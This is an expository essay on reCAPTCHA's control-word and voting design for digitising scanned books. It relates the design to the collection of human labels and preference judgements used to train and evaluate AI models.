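# reCAPTCHA's control words and the collection of reliable human labels for AI

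## Background: CAPTCHAs, scanned books and human labels

reCAPTCHA is a service that websites use to keep automated programs out. Its first version, which ran from 2007 to 2018, showed visitors two distorted words and asked them to type both before they could open an account or buy a ticket. The words came from scanned books and newspapers, and for one of the two the system did not yet have an answer. Visitors were therefore transcribing old print while they proved that they were human, and the people who ran the service had to decide which of those transcriptions to believe.

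Companies that build AI systems now face much the same decision. They collect answers from large numbers of people, many of them strangers, to train and evaluate models, and they usually cannot check each answer. reCAPTCHA is a well-documented example of a system that got reliable answers from unvetted strangers. How far its method applies to AI depends on the conditions it relied on, starting with the CAPTCHA itself.

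### What a CAPTCHA is

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people can pass and current programs cannot. The letters stand for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original proposal, a human judge questioned a person and a machine and tried to tell which was which, whereas in a CAPTCHA the judge is a program. The familiar kind is an image of wavy characters at the bottom of a registration form.

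An online poll in November 1999 showed the need for such a test. The technology site Slashdot asked which graduate school in computer science was best, and logged voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon University nevertheless wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, describes the poll and formalizes the idea of such a test, which the Carnegie Mellon group had introduced in 2000.

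Nobody can prove that a test which people pass is beyond every possible program, since the brain (on a mechanistic view) is a program that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues got around this by borrowing a habit from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that factoring very large numbers is infeasible and then show that breaking a given cipher would require doing it. The CAPTCHA paper puts an unsolved AI problem in the place of factoring. Its definition has these parts:

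- A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- An AI problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program, running for at most time τ, answers a random instance correctly with probability δ or more, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.
- An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is an (α, β)-human executable test with one further property: anyone who had a program that passed it more often than η could use that program to build a (δ, τ) solution to some hard problem.

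In practice, a test needs only some gap between the human success rate, β, and the machine success rate, η, because the tester can repeat it. Suppose people pass a single test 90% of the time and the best program passes 30% of the time. A site that sets ten tests and requires at least seven passes will admit about 99% of people and about 1% of programs. The number of repetitions needed grows with 1/(β − η)², so a narrow gap soon makes the process tiresome for people.

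The definition also depends on the word "current". A problem counts as hard if researchers agree that it is hard at the time, and according to the 2003 paper, many of them expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Manuel Blum, who worked on both the original CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA, made a similar prediction to a reporter for Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted* in 2008: "We'll get a few good years out of reCAPTCHAs."

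The tester must also be able to produce problems automatically *together with their solutions*, a requirement that matters a great deal for reCAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA program does this easily. It picks some random characters, draws them and distorts the drawing, so it already has the correct string to compare with the visitor's answer.

### How scanned books become text

Projects such as Google Books and the non-profit Internet Archive photograph the pages of old books. A photograph of a page is only a grid of dots, so readers can't search it for a phrase. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text that readers can search and read comfortably on a phone. Von Ahn and Cathcart (2009) point out in *Teaching computers to read* that people with impaired sight can also use the converted book.

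In the 2000s, optical character recognition (OCR) did badly on old print. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 report in the journal *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, puts the failure rate at about 20% of words for older prints with faded ink and yellowed pages. In the team's own test, a standard OCR program got 16.5% of the words wrong in *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009) lists blurry lines, ink that has bled together over the years and uneven fonts among the causes, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Stop Spam. Read Books* adds underlining and scribbles by earlier readers.

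People read such pages far more accurately. Transcription firms use a method called "key and verify", in which two typists work independently and someone then resolves every difference between their versions. This method gets more than 99% of words right, but von Ahn and colleagues say it is so expensive that only documents of extreme importance are transcribed this way. The Internet Archive alone was scanning 12,000 books a month in 2007, according to Campus Technology's *CMU Researcher Uses eCommerce Tool To Digitize Books* (2007). If each book had 100,000 words and all of them were old print, a 20% failure rate would leave about 240 million words unread every month.

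### Putting the seconds to use

Meanwhile, people across the web were deciphering distorted text just to get past online forms. Luis von Ahn, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who helped invent the CAPTCHA, estimated in 2007 that people solved 60 million of them a day, at about ten seconds each. "Humanity is wasting 150,000 hours every day on these," he told Campus Technology. The estimate in the *Science* paper a year later was more than 100 million a day. In that paper's test of 1,000 users, a conventional CAPTCHA took an average of 13.5 seconds, which would bring the total to about 375,000 hours a day.

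reCAPTCHA put the time people spent solving CAPTCHAs to use on words that OCR had failed to read. These words suit a CAPTCHA unusually well because programs have already failed on them. But a CAPTCHA also requires the tester to have the correct answer. The website has no answer for these words, so it cannot tell a person from a program that types nonsense. The designers therefore showed each unknown word beside a control word, whose answer the system already had, and graded the visitor on the control word.

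Using scanned words conflicted with the 2003 paper, which had ruled out any CAPTCHA whose security depends on keeping a database secret. A program cannot generate scanned words and their answers afresh, so reCAPTCHA had to store its control words and their answers. The *Science* paper states that its security argument assumes no attacker has compromised that store.

The Carnegie Mellon team launched the service in May 2007, and von Ahn founded a company around it in 2008 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Perfect Fit*). The *Science* paper appeared online in August 2008 and in print that September. By then, more than 40,000 websites had registered, and in the first year their visitors had deciphered over 440 million words. Google announced on 16 September 2009 that it had bought the company, when more than 100,000 sites were using the tests. In December 2014, Google disclosed that software could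 read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy (The Register, 2014). Google's *Changelog* lists 31 March 2018 as the planned closing date for version 1, and its entry for the shutdown is dated 1 April.

### Why AI developers need human answers

Transcribing a faded word is one example of a wider kind of work, in which people look at an item and give answers, and someone else combines the answers and records a result. Each person who answers is a contributor, whether a web user, a volunteer or a paid worker. A label is the final answer recorded for an item and used to train or evaluate an AI system.

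The oldest use of labels is direct training. A developer who wants a car to recognise pedestrians gathers street images, has people mark the pedestrians, and trains a model to reproduce the marks. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes the labellers whose work helps cars recognise pedestrians and chatbots write natural-sounding sentences. If the marks are consistently wrong in some way, the model will learn the mistake.

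For chatbots a single correct output seldom exists, so developers also collect preference judgements. In a preference judgement a contributor sees two or more AI responses to the same request and chooses the better one. People cannot judge every response a model produces during training, which may run to millions, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model, which learns from preference judgements to give any response a score. In the usual set-up, if responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will choose A with probability

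1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions best fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Errors in human judgements carry over into the models trained on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common ones, including a preference for long answers because they look more helpful, and for fluent answers that are wrong. A reward model trained on such choices will give higher scores for length and fluency, and a chatbot trained to maximize those scores will give long-winded, confident answers.

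Developers also need human answers to measure how good a finished model is. Sometimes they use an answer key, a fixed set of questions with correct answers written by experts, and sometimes they ask people to compare two models' responses and count the votes. In either case, a faulty human answer distorts the measurement without changing the model. A distorted measurement can be harder to notice than a model that behaves badly.

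Better AI has not ended the demand for this work, but it has shifted it toward better-paid people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor supply AI laboratories with doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models, and that a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same trade, explains the expense. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. There is no such test for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria that could take its place.

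### Trusting an answer nobody has checked

In principle, someone could have checked any reCAPTCHA transcription against the page. The team did this for 50 newspaper articles, using two professional transcribers, but checking every word would have meant paying for the labour that reCAPTCHA was meant to replace. Much AI labelling has the same problem. A right answer exists, and a second lawyer, for example, could confirm what the first one wrote, but that would cost another $400 an hour.

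Preference judgements are harder to check, because two people can disagree without either being mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, split a set of human-labelled comparisons into objective ones, where the label was uncontroversial, and subjective ones, where people might reasonably differ. Language models and human curators then labelled the comparisons again. The new labels matched the originals in 87% of the objective cases and 77% of the subjective ones. The 13% disagreement on objective cases can be read as mostly labelling error, but it is much less clear how to interpret the 23% on subjective cases.

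People asked for an opinion tend to give one whether or not they have one, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether they have collected preferences at all before asking how to combine them. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent contributors from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

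The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) treats the general situation as what economists call a principal-agent problem with hidden information, in which one party wants to know something that only the other can observe, and the other can report anything, true or false, without a direct penalty. Paying per answer makes the problem worse because it rewards quick, careless answers. An alternative is to pay people for agreeing with one another, but *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes two problems such a scheme has to overcome. Contributors can collude by all giving the same answer, which produces perfect agreement but no information, and honest contributors who suspect that most others disagree with them have a reason to hide their views.

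When the correct answers are known, the 2024 review recommends comparing responses with them directly rather than using agreement schemes. reCAPTCHA had a stored answer for only one of its two words, the control word. If a visitor typed that word correctly, the system treated their answer for the other word as a plausible reading. This assumes that the visitor read both words with the same ability and care. A visitor who could tell which word was the control could type it correctly and enter anything at all for the other, and the system would still record that entry as plausible.

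## The control word: deciding whether to record an answer

### From scanned page to challenge

Each challenge started with a scanned page. According to the *Science* paper, reCAPTCHA ran two different OCR programs on the page and lined up their outputs. It marked a word as "suspicious" if the two programs read it differently or if it was not in an English dictionary. In a typical book, it marked about a quarter of the words.

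The sorting worked well. About 96% of the suspicious words were ones that at least one program had misread. Both programs had read the other 4% correctly, and therefore identically, so the dictionary must have lacked those words (surnames are a likely example). Of the words that reCAPTCHA left unmarked, both programs had read 99.74% correctly. An unmarked word could be wrong only if both programs made the same mistake and the result was a real word, such as "modem" for "modern". At that rate, a 100,000-word book with 75,000 unmarked words would contain about 195 such errors. Visitors could not correct them because reCAPTCHA showed people only suspicious words.

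reCAPTCHA then put each suspicious word into an image with a control word. Von Ahn, Blum and Maurer (2008), in *Controlling Access to Computer Systems and for Annotating Media Files*, their patent application for the method, call the control word the "verify" part of the challenge and the unknown word the "read" part. The control words came from the same scanned print. Each had once been an unknown word that defeated both OCR programs and that the first three visitors had all read the same way. The stored answer was therefore a well-supported reading that no expert had checked. The patent application allows for mistakes: if visitors keep getting a control word "wrong", the system can turn it back into an unknown word.

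About 4% of all the words in the scanned books qualified as controls, or roughly one in six of the suspicious words. Choosing controls this way also fitted the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because a program that could read half of them without stealing the answers would raise OCR accuracy on the same books by two percentage points.

In the *Science* paper's example, the unknown word is "morning" and the control word is "overlooks". reCAPTCHA distorted both words, put them in random order and asked the visitor to type them. What happened next depended only on "overlooks":

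| The visitor types | Does the visitor pass? | Recorded for the unknown word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| morning overlooks | Yes | "morning" |
| mourning overlooks | Yes | "mourning" |
| xxxx overlooks | Yes | "xxxx" |
| morning overlook | No | Nothing |

reCAPTCHA treated a recorded answer only as a plausible guess and compared it with other people's guesses. But it either recorded an answer or discarded it, based only on the visitor's answer to that challenge's control word. It did not keep a running score for each visitor, so someone who had passed fifty challenges had no more influence on the next unknown word than someone who had just passed their first. In the patent application, von Ahn and colleagues do suggest using a visitor's history, but to respond to people who answer suspiciously many challenges in a short time. The system could give them longer or more distorted words, or in extreme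 cases refuse them access.

The check seems to have varied in strictness. In the *Science* paper, a single typing mistake in the control word means failure, whereas the patent application describes a version that allows, for instance, one typo per word. Google's documentation for version 1 says that the service might accept minor errors when it was confident that the user was human. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA accepting an invalid response to a challenge*, the current service sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, because the answer is only one of several signals it uses to judge whether a visitor is human. A pass therefore no longer shows that the visitor answered correctly, whereas in version 1 it showed that they had typed the control word, or something very close to it.

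### What a pass is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Here the evidence is a pass, and the two explanations are that a careful reader answered or that a program guessed at random.

In the patent application, von Ahn and colleagues put the accuracy of a single human transcriber at over 95% of words, so suppose that a careful reader gets the control word right 95% of the time. reCAPTCHA had more than 100,000 control words, so a random guess succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts. The likelihood ratio is

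0.95 / 0.00001 = 95,000.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a website is under such heavy attack that guessing programs make 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the odds that an attempt comes from a careful reader are 1 to 999 before the test. After a pass, they are about 95 to 1 in favour of the reader.

Failing the control word is much weaker evidence about a visitor than passing it. Careful readers fail 5% of the time and guessers nearly always, so a failure raises the odds that the visitor is guessing by a factor of only 20. On a site where careful readers make 99 of every 100 attempts, they also make about five in six of the failures. reCAPTCHA discarded those people's readings of the unknown word too, but it could always show the word to someone else, since visitors solved more than 1.2 billion challenges in its first year.

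The figure of one in 100,000 holds only because reCAPTCHA served every control word equally often, so a common word like "today" was no more likely to come up than "abridged". If the words had appeared as often as they do in print, a program could have typed the most common one every time. If "the" made up one control word in 50, for example, a program that always typed it would pass 2% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 95,000 to about 48. Always typing the most common control word is the best strategy for a program that guesses blindly, and it succeeds least often when all the words are equally common.

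The ratio also depends on which visitor the careful reader is compared with. According to the *Science* paper, the convention is that a program should pass a CAPTCHA at most once in 10,000 tries, and a CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program passes at least 5% of the time. The table adds two kinds of human visitor, with an invented pass rate for the hasty reader.

| Alternative to a careful reader | Chance of passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
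| --- | --- | --- |
| Program guessing among 100,000 words | 0.00001 | 95,000 |
| Program at the conventional limit | 0.0001 | 9,500 |
| Program that has broken the CAPTCHA | 0.05 | 19 |
| Hasty human reader | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Person who reads only the control word | 0.95 | 1 |

A single control word separates readers from guessers very well but barely distinguishes good readers from mediocre ones. The designers therefore had to assume that visitors could not tell which word the system was checking, that anyone who tried on one word also tried on the other, and that both words took the same skill to read.

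### Telling the two words apart

The inventors recognized that the two words needed to look alike. The first claim of their US patent, reproduced in RPX's *Methods and apparatuses for controlling access to computer systems*, covers a challenge that does not identify which part is which. In the Canadian application, von Ahn and colleagues expect the best results when the two parts have a similar font, size and amount of distortion. They suggest taking both from the same document so that the typeface and the ageing of the paper match. If the words still look different, the system can distort one more than the other to make them look more alike.

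In *Breaking reCAPTCHA* (2011), Baecher, Büscher and colleagues studied versions of the service in use up to late 2010. They note that visitors could tell the control word from the other word, though ideally the two would be indistinguishable. While collecting solved challenges, the researchers found that a person could quickly learn the difference by looking closely. Visitors could confirm a correct guess because the system let them through with a wrong answer for the other word.

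The published design suggests two reasons for this. One is the equal-frequency rule, which protected the control word from guessing programs but also helped people to spot it. Unknown words turned up roughly as often as they do in damaged print, while any given control word turned up about once in 100,000 challenges. If "and" made up one unknown word in 200, then when a visitor saw "and", the odds were 500 to 1 that it was the unknown word. The other reason is legibility. Three people had already agreed on every control word, but an unknown word might be half a word, or a spot of dirt that the OCR software had mistaken for text.

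Google had changed the look of the challenges several times by 2010, so the finding may not fully apply to the 2007 and 2008 versions, which produced the accuracy results in the *Science* paper. But a design that depends on people not noticing a difference can easily fail when the same people see it every week.

### Why a visitor would bother with both words

Nobody paid visitors to read the unknown word, and the website let them in whether or not they read it correctly. Von Ahn and colleagues argue that a visitor who can't tell which word is the control will get in faster and more pleasantly by solving both than by trying to guess which one is required.

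The arithmetic supports them, though only just. Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, calculate the expected time to get past a CAPTCHA as t/a, where t is the time per attempt and a is the chance of passing. In the *Science* paper's user test, a reCAPTCHA took 13.06 seconds on average, so an honest visitor with 95% accuracy should expect to spend 13.06/0.95, or about 13.7 seconds. A lazy visitor who reads one word, chosen at random, and types rubbish for the other saves at most half the time per attempt but also halves the chance of passing. The expected time is then at least 6.53/0.475, which is also about 13.7 seconds. The lazy visitor also has to wait for more new challenges to load, so being lazy takes slightly longer overall.

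A visitor who correctly picks out the control word nine times in ten, and reads only the word they pick, passes 85.5% of the time and expects to spend only 7.6 seconds. The incentive to read both words therefore depends almost entirely on the words looking alike.

Most people probably never did this calculation. Visitors who wanted to buy a concert ticket saw two words and a box and typed what they saw, and some liked the idea of helping to digitise books. The *Science* paper mentions that websites typically received fewer complaints after switching to reCAPTCHA, and cites many approving blog posts. This is weak evidence about how much effort people made, but it is consistent with most of them having no particular reason to cheat. People who set out to rig a TIME magazine poll did have a reason, and they typed only the word that the system checked.

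### Whether both words took the same skill

Visitors typed the control word correctly in 96.1% of more than a billion responses. The rate varied in ways that affect how strongly a correct control word supports the visitor's answer to the other word.

Visitors' success rates ranged from 97.1% to 97.4% across English-speaking countries and from 92.6% to 96.9% across other countries. The error rate in the lowest-scoring country was nearly three times that in the highest-scoring one. In non-English-speaking countries, a reCAPTCHA took 16.32 seconds on average, compared with 13.91 for a conventional CAPTCHA of random characters, which requires no English. These differences do the method little harm, because a visitor who struggles with English will probably struggle with both words, and an error on the control word will sometimes keep their answer from being recorded.

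Word length is more of a problem, because visitors read longer control words more accurately. They read four-letter words correctly 93.7% of the time, five-letter words 95.7%, six-letter words 96.4% and seven-letter words 96.7%. The *Science* paper attributes this to the extra context in longer words, and the effect was weaker in countries where English is not the native language, which fits that explanation. The two words in a challenge could differ in length, so a correct answer to "overlooks" is slightly weaker evidence for the visitor's reading of a blurred four-letter word than of a blurred nine-letter one.

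A larger difference comes from how reCAPTCHA chose its control words. They were hard for OCR software, but three people in a row had already managed to read each one, whereas unknown words had not been tested this way. In the patent application, von Ahn and colleagues also propose reusing the challenges that people find easiest, which would widen the difference. The 96.1% success rate therefore applies to words selected for being legible, and the rate on unknown words was very likely lower.

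An independent test supports this. Bursztein and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to solve thousands of CAPTCHAs from 13 image-based services, with three workers on each. All three typed the same answer to a reCAPTCHA only 42.7% of the time. The researchers had no answer key, so they assumed all three workers were right when they agreed, two when two answers matched, and one when all three differed. Under this generous assumption, the workers solved 75% of reCAPTCHAs correctly (77.2% for native English speakers and 73.8% for others).

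That figure isn't directly comparable with 96.1%, because it covers both words. If the workers read control words as well as ordinary visitors did, and if mistakes on the two words were unrelated, they read the unknown words correctly about 78% of the time. The true figure for ordinary visitors was probably higher. The same workers scored 93% on eBay's CAPTCHAs, while eBay itself recorded a 98.5% success rate. Some of the disagreement on reCAPTCHA may also have been over capitals and punctuation, which many users leave out.

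Second attempts after a failure give the best clue to how well one word predicts another. When a visitor failed and someone at the same network address tried again within 30 seconds, the second attempt succeeded 89.9% of the time. That is well below 96.1%, so a failure carries some information about the person, or at least about the address. But most people who had just failed got the next word right, so reCAPTCHA was probably throwing away many correct readings.

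Suppose that 85% of reCAPTCHA's visitors read any word correctly 98% of the time, and the other 15% do so 85% of the time. Overall they would pass 96.05% of challenges, and visitors who had just failed one would pass the next 90.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the real ones. If reCAPTCHA recorded every answer, 96.05% of the recorded answers would be right, and if it recorded answers only from visitors who passed, 96.27% would be. (In general, the gain is the variance in people's accuracy divided by its mean, as long as the two words are equally hard.) Among people who were trying to read the words, then, the control word improved the accuracy of the recorded answers by about a fifth of a percentage point. Almost all of its value lay in keeping out programs and people who were not reading at all. Any further gain in accuracy had to come from comparing several people's answers.

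## Votes, threshold and rejection: from answers to a label

### The voting rule

reCAPTCHA counted each recorded answer as one vote. The two OCR programs that had already tried the word voted too, with half a vote per reading. The system kept showing the word to new visitors, with a different random distortion each time, until one reading had at least 2.5 votes. That reading became the label and went into the digitized text.

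The designers report in the *Science* paper that these weights seemed to work best in practice. Accuracy did not depend much on the exact values as long as a person's answer counted for more than a program's.

The two programs could contribute at most one vote between them. One visitor who agreed with both would bring a reading to only 2 votes, which was not enough, so at least two people always had to give the same answer. Two were enough if either program agreed with them (1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5), but otherwise a third person had to give that answer too.

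Because votes were counted in halves, the designers had few thresholds to choose from. At a threshold of 2, two people who gave the same answer could have settled a word even if neither program's reading matched theirs, and so could one person whose answer matched both programs' readings. At a threshold of 3, nearly every word would have needed three people, since the programs seldom gave the same reading of a suspicious word.

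The readings in these three cases are invented:

| Printed word | OCR readings | Visitors' answers, in order | Votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| harvest | harvest, barvest | harvest, harvest | harvest 2.5, barvest 0.5 | Accepted after two answers |
| clerk | derk, c1erk | clerk, clerk, clerk | clerk 3, derk 0.5, c1erk 0.5 | Accepted after three answers; becomes a control word |
| burned | burned, bumed | burned, turned, burned | burned 2.5, turned 1, bumed 0.5 | Accepted after three answers |

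One program read "harvest" correctly, and two visitors confirmed its answer. The first two visitors also agreed on "clerk", but no program had given the same answer, so it had only 2 votes. For "burned", the first visitor and one program together contributed 1.5 votes, the second visitor misread the word, and the third brought the total to 2.5, which was enough. If both programs had misread "burned", the same three visitors would have produced only 2 votes, and reCAPTCHA would have asked a fourth.

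Only "clerk" becomes a control word, because promotion required the first three human answers to match each other and differ from both OCR readings. The second condition follows from the vote count: if either program had agreed with the first two people, the word would have been settled without a third answer. A word that reached the threshold after an early disagreement was good enough for the book but never became a control. The stricter standard makes sense because a wrong control word does more harm than a single wrong word in the book. It causes the system to reject people who read the word correctly and discard their other answers too.

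### An earlier rule, and similar ones elsewhere

The patent application by von Ahn and colleagues describes a looser version. Two matching human answers settled a word, regardless of what the OCR programs had read. If the answers differed, the system asked more visitors until one answer had a majority, counting each OCR reading as half a vote. A word could serve as a control after a single plausible guess, and visitors' answers to it still counted as evidence of its correct reading. The first claim of the US patent, which RPX reproduces, requires only "a predetermined level of confidence", without giving a number.

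Letting a word serve as both a control and an unknown word made the system faster. According to the patent application, visitors had solved over 250 million challenges and deciphered over 150 million words after six months. That is about 1.7 challenges per word, although every word needed at least two people, which makes sense if each challenge could supply evidence about both of its words. In the published version, only the answer to the unknown word counted as a vote.

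Genealogists and archivists use similar rules, but with people in place of reCAPTCHA's OCR programs. FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* describes how two volunteers indexed each historical record. If they agreed, the index went straight to publication. If not, an experienced volunteer called an arbitrator chose between their answers. The two volunteers usually differed somewhere in a batch, and nearly four million images were waiting for an arbitrator at the time of writing. FromThePage, a crowdsourcing platform, describes an archive's rule in which a third transcriber breaks ties and staff decide if all three differ. reCAPTCHA had no experts to settle disagreements, so it could only ask more visitors or give up on the word.

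### Giving up on a word

Each challenge had a button to request a new pair of words. If six users rejected an unknown word this way before any reading reached the threshold, reCAPTCHA discarded the word as unreadable. Because the distortion changed each time, six rejections pointed to a problem in the scan itself, such as a spot of dirt.

The button applied to both words, so a visitor could not indicate which one was the problem. It was more likely to be the unknown word, since three people had already read every control word.

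Without a way to reject an item, the system has to record some answer for it, and that answer will be wrong. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that had this problem. Snapshot Serengeti asked more than 28,000 volunteers to identify the animals in 1.51 million photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. The project retired a photograph once ten volunteers had named the same species, or once 25 had named any species. Photographs that seemed empty had separate limits. The most popular answer became the label.

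Volunteers could choose "nothing here" but not "I don't know", because students who tested a prototype had overused "I don't know". Experts later reviewed 3,829 of the photographs and found 29 in which nobody could identify the animal. The volunteers' labels for all 29 were necessarily wrong and made up more than a third of all errors.

Swanson and colleagues still advise against an "I don't know" option. Even a wrong guess can distinguish a small nocturnal insect-eater from a large hoofed animal, and a high share of "nothing here" answers turned out to be a good sign that a photograph was impossible to identify. Overuse was less of a risk for reCAPTCHA, because visitors who pressed its button received another pair of words and still had to solve it to enter the website.

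Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, explain why impossible items need a separate remedy. They reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who do it. They distinguish error, where the contributor did not follow the instructions, from impossibility, where the data do not contain enough information to answer. Retraining or removing contributors can reduce errors but does nothing for an unreadable scan, which someone has to reprocess or throw out. Low agreement alone does not show which problem a project has. The six-rejection rule gave reCAPTCHA a signal about the item, separate from any about the people answering.

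### How many answers a word needed

The *Science* paper gives the number of human responses that words needed:

| Human responses | Share of suspicious words |
| --- | --- |
| Two | 67.87% |
| Three | 17.86% |
| Four | 7.10% |
| Five | 3.11% |
| Six or more, including discarded words | 4.06% |

If every word in the last row had needed exactly six responses, the average would be

2(0.6787) + 3(0.1786) + 4(0.0710) + 5(0.0311) + 6(0.0406) ≈ 2.58.

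Some words needed more answers, so the true average was at least about 2.6 per word. The first year's average was similar, at 2.7 solved challenges per word (1.2 billion challenges for 440 million deciphered words).

The average number of answers per word was low because reCAPTCHA collected more answers only when the existing ones had not identified the word. By mid-2008, visitors were deciphering more than 4 million suspicious words a day, the equivalent of about 160 books. If every word had required five answers, the same visitors would have deciphered only about half as many.

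Two visitors' answers were enough only when they matched the reading of at least one OCR program. So for more than two-thirds of suspicious words, a program had already produced the reading that reCAPTCHA accepted, and the visitors' answers showed which program was right.

The words that both programs misread were also harder for people. In the accuracy test described below, these made up 7.3% of all words, which would be about 28% of the suspicious ones. Only about 16% of suspicious words became control words, so the first three visitors agreed on little more than half of the words that both programs had misread. If visitors' answers were independent, each would have typed the agreed reading about 83% of the time, since 0.83³ is about 0.57. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of text, but it is well below the 96.1% success rate on control words and closer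 to the 78% inferred for unknown words from the Mechanical Turk experiment.

### The accuracy test

The team measured accuracy on the 50 *New York Times* articles that two professionals had transcribed. The articles were a random sample from 1860, 1865, 1908, 1935 and 1970. A word counted as an error if any letter was wrong. Wherever reCAPTCHA's text differed from the professional transcript, someone inspected the transcript and corrected it if the professionals had made the mistake. The team put the output of one OCR program through the same process.

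| Method | Errors in 24,080 words | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One standard OCR program | 3,976 | 83.5% |
| reCAPTCHA | 216 | 99.1% |
| Professional transcripts before correction | 189 | 99.2% |

By this measure, strangers who saw one word at a time were almost as accurate as professionals who could read whole sentences. But the result only just supports the headline claim of more than 99% accuracy. Another 25 errors would have put reCAPTCHA below 99%, and with only 50 articles, a few badly scanned ones could easily have added that many.

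The patent application reports figures more favorable to reCAPTCHA from a test on 50 articles from the same five years: over 99.5% for reCAPTCHA and 82% for OCR. It also reports more errors in the professional transcripts than in reCAPTCHA's text. The designers do not explain the change. It does not show that the stricter voting rule made things worse, because the OCR result changed too, which suggests that the software or the scoring was different.

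The "over 99%" accuracy that transcription firms commonly guaranteed, and that reCAPTCHA matched, is also a modest standard for professional work. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken (2013), in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, checked 7,208 pages from 170 historical German books, each typed by two people independently. They found 830 transcription errors, or about 91 per million characters. If a word and the space after it take up seven characters, roughly one word in 1,600 was wrong, compared with one in 111 for reCAPTCHA. Part of the gap may come from the material and the preparation, since the typists had detailed guidelines and notes on each book.

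### Accuracy on the suspicious words alone

The 99.1% figure covers all the words in the articles, including the majority that no visitor saw. The *Science* paper does not give the accuracy for suspicious words alone, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose that reCAPTCHA marked 25% of the words in these articles as suspicious, as it did in a typical book. That makes 6,020 suspicious words and 18,060 unmarked ones. The OCR programs' error rate on unmarked words was 0.26%, which accounts for about 47 of the 216 errors. The other 169 would be among the suspicious words, giving an error rate of

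169 / 6,020 ≈ 2.8%,

or an accuracy of roughly 97%. By the same arithmetic, the OCR program in the test read only about 35% of the suspicious words correctly. The improvement from 35% to 97% is a better measure of what the visitors and the voting rule achieved than the improvement from 83.5% to 99.1%.

The estimate does not depend much on the 25% figure. The accuracy would be 96.6% if 20% of the words had been suspicious, and 97.6% if 30% had been. Two other complications matter more.

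The biggest sources of error, according to von Ahn and colleagues, were segmentation, in which OCR software decides where each word begins and ends, and the alignment of the two programs' outputs. In some cases both programs missed a word or a group of words entirely, so no visitor could read it. If half of the 169 errors arose this way, voting produced the right label for about 98.6% of the suspicious words.

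reCAPTCHA also cleaned up people's answers, so the estimate does not measure the votes alone. Visitors often left out capitals and punctuation, ran the two words together or swapped neighbouring letters, and Turkish users frequently typed an "i" without its dot. The patent application describes several corrections. If an answer had no space, the system looked for one of the two words inside it to find where the space belonged. When it compared answers, it allowed for common slips such as hitting a nearby key. It also used how often each word appeared in the particular book to choose the most likely reading.

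These word frequencies restored some of the context that visitors lacked. A visitor might struggle to read a blurred surname on its own, but if the name appeared 300 times elsewhere in the novel, the system could favour it over a similar word that never appeared. Without this step, accuracy on the suspicious words would probably have been lower.

### What agreement cannot catch

A voting rule works well when people make different mistakes. If each reader misreads 5% of words and their mistakes are independent, two readers will both misread the same word only 0.25% of the time. They will type the same wrong answer even less often, since most words can be misread in several ways. The error rate on suspicious words, near 2.8%, is more than ten times the 0.25% figure. Segmentation probably explains part of the difference, and the greater difficulty of those words explains another part. But readers'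 mistakes are also related to one another. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge in the patent application that errors are "not fully independent across multiple humans".

Related mistakes can arise simply because some words are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of readers misread each of the easy words, which make up 90% of the text, and 41% misread each of the hard ones. The average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that two readers both misread a word is

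0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

almost seven times the figure for words of equal difficulty. (In general, the chance is the square of the average error rate plus the variance in error rates between words.) Asking more people helps with these words as long as their mistakes differ, because the answers will then conflict and the correct reading can still come out ahead.

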